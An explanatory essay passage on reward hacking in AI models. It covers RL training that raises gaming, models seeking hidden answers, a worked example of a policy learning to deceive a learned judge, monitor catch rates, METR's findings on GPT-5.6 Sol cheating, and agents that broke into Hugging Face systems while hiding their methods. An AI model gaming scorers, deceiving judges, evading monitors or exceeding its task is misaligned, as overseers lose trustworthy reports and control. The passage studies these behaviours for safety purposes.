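Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with more reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Both models were given tasks with a flaw they could exploit. In one task, a salesperson's assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, the model learned that a grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer.

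The further training raised the rate of gaming in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, which makes sense if the models learned to game from coding tasks with automatic scoring. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general change in how the models reason.

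In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models difficult repairs to make in large software projects, after removing every trace of the finished repairs. Nearly every model still looked for them, mostly on the hardest tasks and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments where someone has left the answer accessible. METR saw o3 similarly try to read nonexistent answers to contest problems.

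When Ozer and Nti described 200 workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol, it never chose the shortcut and mostly gave moral reasons for refusing. It then cheated in 86% of the programming attempts. This supports the second position's claim that getting a concept into a system doesn't make the system act on it. It also shows a weakness in Matthew Barnett's proposal to ask a language model which outcomes are good. Designers might get good judgments from such a model, but they couldn't infer from them what the model itself would do.

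### Training against a learned judge

Programs can check whether code passes a test, but nobody has a program that checks whether a chess game was fair. Developers therefore also use learned judges, such as reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, and language models that grade outputs according to written instructions. A learned judge can come much closer to the considered verdict than a button can, but it may not stay as close when a system is trained to get high scores from it.

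A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose that before training an AI loses 69.9% of its games, wins 30% fairly, and in the remaining 0.1% deceives the judge. The judge gives 0 for a loss, 1 for a fair win and 1.5 for a deception, which looks to it like an unusually brilliant win. In an idealised form of training that penalises the AI for moving far from its original behaviour, the share of games of each kind becomes proportional to

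*p* × *e*^(*λs*),

where *p* is its original share, *s* is the judge's score, and *λ* measures how hard training pushes for high scores. All the numbers here are invented.

| Strength of training, *λ* | Fair wins | Deceptions | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 75.5% | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 3.8% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 1.17 |
| 15 | 14.2% | 85.8% | 1.43 |

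Moderate training against this judge works very well, and most of the improvement is real. With more training, fair wins become rarer while the judge's average score keeps rising, so developers who watched only the score would think the AI was still improving. The judge never gets worse at judging any particular game. Its mistakes are harmless at first because the AI rarely produces games that the judge gets wrong.

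*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes real training with loopholes of this sort, including flawed reward models. The researchers trained language models until their scores beat those of models trained without loopholes. They counted a response as hacking if it earned the reward only while the loophole existed. In one maths setting where the prompt contained a hint, a small model learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. They planted these loopholes, so the results show that a model can learn to use a judge's flaws but not how common such flaws are in practice.

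Language models that grade other models also make many mistakes before anyone trains against them. Two judges in Prasad and colleagues' experiment agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on the tasks where the data contained no pattern to learn, one classified 11.7% of runs as reward hacking and the other 21.0%. Zhong and colleagues found that language models caught 86% to 89% of cheating on their small tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the large ones.

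Developers could penalise an AI each time such a monitor catches it cheating. If the monitor catches 65 out of 100 cheats, and training eliminates exactly the kinds it catches, the AI will cheat less, but the monitor will catch none of the cheating that remains. METR warns that such penalties may teach models to cheat more subtly, and cites OpenAI work in which some did. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring, then fixing those flaws instead of punishing the model. In the chess example, the organisers would put a camera over the board.

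### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scorer

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model run with the same standard agent software. METR counted a run as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It added that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate.

Cheating was so common that METR couldn't say how capable the model was. METR normally estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A chess federation would have the same difficulty rating an AI that won some games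 fairly and was merely announced the winner of others.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They also wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way, and put a lot of effort into looking as if they had.

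These agents knew that the attack was outside their task. They also knew in detail what a careful judge would disapprove of, and they used that knowledge to work out what to hide. METR had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to analyse the enormous record, so its account of the agents' motives may be wrong in places. Still, the account closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2013 description of an AI that understood the difference perfectly well.

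### How often models do what people meant

Most of these experiments use tasks that an agent can't complete honestly, or offer it a tempting shortcut, which ordinary work does less often. If one task in 100 were impossible, a model that cheated on 86% of the impossible tasks and no others would cheat on less than 1% of all tasks. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs across a broad set of software tasks, although METR may have missed some cases. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run.

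*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports overall reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, so their 0% rates weren't due to a general failure to complete them. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the newer Claude models explicitly reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts.

But good behaviour on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in BAITBENCH, at 76.1%, even though Anthropic's models had the lowest rates in several other experiments. Some of the difference must come from BAITBENCH's broad definition and its emphasis on the score. Similarly, an AI might refuse to bribe an arbiter but see nothing wrong with getting the opponent's train cancelled.

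Models given the same tasks, tools and instructions cheated in anywhere from 0% to 100% of attempts, so training evidently matters a great deal. Developers have repaired exploitable training tasks, given graders more detailed criteria, and added special prompts during training to limit what a model learns from exploits. *EvilGenie* shows gaming falling over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but no clear decline across all developers. Zhong and colleagues also found less cheating in Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 than in the older Sonnet 3.7, and less improvement at OpenAI. These comparisons are between whole models, so they can't isolate which change in training made the difference.

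They also can't distinguish a model that has stopped pursuing the announced result from one that has become better at hiding how it gets that result. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had found and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. To tell which has happened, an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, including information about how the model was trained, because running more tests before release wouldn't be enough.
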